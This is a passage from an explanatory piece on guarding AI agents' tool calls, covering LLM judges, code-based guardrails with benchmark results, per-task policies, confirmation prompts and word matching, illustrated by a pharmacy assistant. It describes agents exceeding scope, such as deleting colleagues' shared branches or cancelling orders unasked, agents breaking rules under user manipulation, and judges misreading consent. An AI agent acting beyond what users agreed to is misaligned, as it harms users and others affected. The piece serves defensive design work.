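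In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A judge that has access to the user's request can therefore still get its scope wrong. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" of a software project may mean only the copies on their own computer, but the agent also deletes branches that colleagues share.

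### Fixed rules for tool calls

Hong, She and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* that developers leave too many decisions to models. They studied symbolic guardrails, rules in ordinary program code that check a tool call before it runs. A rule can test the tool's name, its arguments or the order of calls. For example, before an airline's agent can call `cancel_ticket(user, ticket)`, the software checks that the ticket belongs to that user. Another rule blocks every tool except login until the customer has logged in.

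The researchers examined the written requirements for three agents and counted how many such rules could enforce.

| Benchmark | Agent's job | Enforceable requirements |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Airline customer service | 42 of 51 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | Voice assistant in a car | 17 of 18 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench | Medical records | 34 of 57 (60%) |

Nearly all of the enforceable requirements needed only simple checks, such as comparing two identifiers. But these shares come from a favourable selection of benchmarks. Of the 80 that Hong and colleagues reviewed, only seven stated requirements precisely enough to verify, and the team analysed two of those. They used language models to write the requirements for the medical agent. The shares are also of requirements, so the airline agent's 82% doesn't measure how many of its off-task actions rules would catch.

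For the requirements they cover, the rules work much better than instructions. Even with all the requirements in the system prompt, agents without guardrails broke at least one enforceable requirement in 20% to 78% of task runs. The highest rate came from tasks where the user deliberately tried to manipulate the agent. With guardrails, the rate was necessarily zero because the software rejected every call that broke a rule. The agents also completed at least as many tasks as they did without guardrails. On the car tasks, GPT-5's success rate rose from 59% to 72%, possibly because the agent received an error message describing its mistake and could try again.

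Hong and colleagues found four kinds of requirement that rules couldn't express: those that concern tone, forbid the agent to make things up, prescribe the steps of a conversation (such as asking for a customer's details before the details of the trip), or call for common sense. One of the common-sense requirements tells the airline's agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, and applying it means deciding what counts as asking.

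The pharmacy's problem is of this last kind. A rule that checks whether the customer owns order 48213 would stop the agent from cancelling a stranger's order, but it would allow the call under both assignments because the customer owns the order in each case.

Requiring confirmation would separate the cancellations customers want from those they don't. If the software asked "Cancel order 48213?" before every cancellation, a customer who only wanted to know whether the order was ready would say no. The rule still doesn't interpret the request, but the customer supplies the missing information. Confirmation works best for rare and serious actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of its permission prompts, and that people who see many of them stop paying close attention.

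### Rules written for each assignment

Before the agent starts work, Sapien uses a language model to read the user's request and the tool descriptions and write a policy for that task. To make enforcement reliable, ordinary software then checks most of the policy, and an LLM judge checks only the conditions that code can't test. For a request to refund someone who sent money last week, the policy could require the agent to list recent transactions first, then allow a payment only to a sender on that list and only for the amount that sender paid.

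At the pharmacy, the question "Is my second order ready yet?" would produce a policy that permits only order lookups, so the software would reject `cancel_order(48213)`. The request to cancel the duplicate would produce a policy that permits a lookup followed by one cancellation.

On two sets of test tasks, agents under Sapien's policies succeeded nearly as often as agents without them. But Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a vague request leads to a broad policy that might permit harmful calls. For example, if a customer writes "Please sort out my second order", the language model has to infer whether that includes cancelling it, much as Anthropic's judge has to infer what a user has agreed to.

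### Choosing a check for each action

The pharmacy should start by removing any tool that the assistant never needs, since an assistant without `send_money` can't send money. Fixed rules can handle actions that depend on facts in the pharmacy's records, such as who placed an order or whether it has already left the building. When an action is legitimate only if the customer wants it, checking it requires the assignment. The pharmacy can then ask the customer to confirm, generate a policy from the request, or give an LLM judge both the request and the tool call.

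Word matching is still useful for the parts of a call that have a fixed form, such as tool names, server addresses and file names. A rule could protect every file whose name begins with `.env`, which would have saved the credentials in the tidying task. It would also block a user who wanted to delete such a file, so asking for confirmation might be better than refusing.

A check can also require one exact word before the agent can use a tool. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking an airline's compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly "compensation". On its own, this rule would keep the tools blocked for customers who write "money back", but the agent could tell them which word to type.

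Some tool calls contain ordinary language, such as the text of an email or a web search. A vocabulary check can process this text as it does a customer's message, probably with the same strengths and weaknesses. A list of words foreign to the domain could flag a web search for Python code, but it would probably allow a search for "blood pressure tablets swollen ankles", even if the customer had asked only for a refill.
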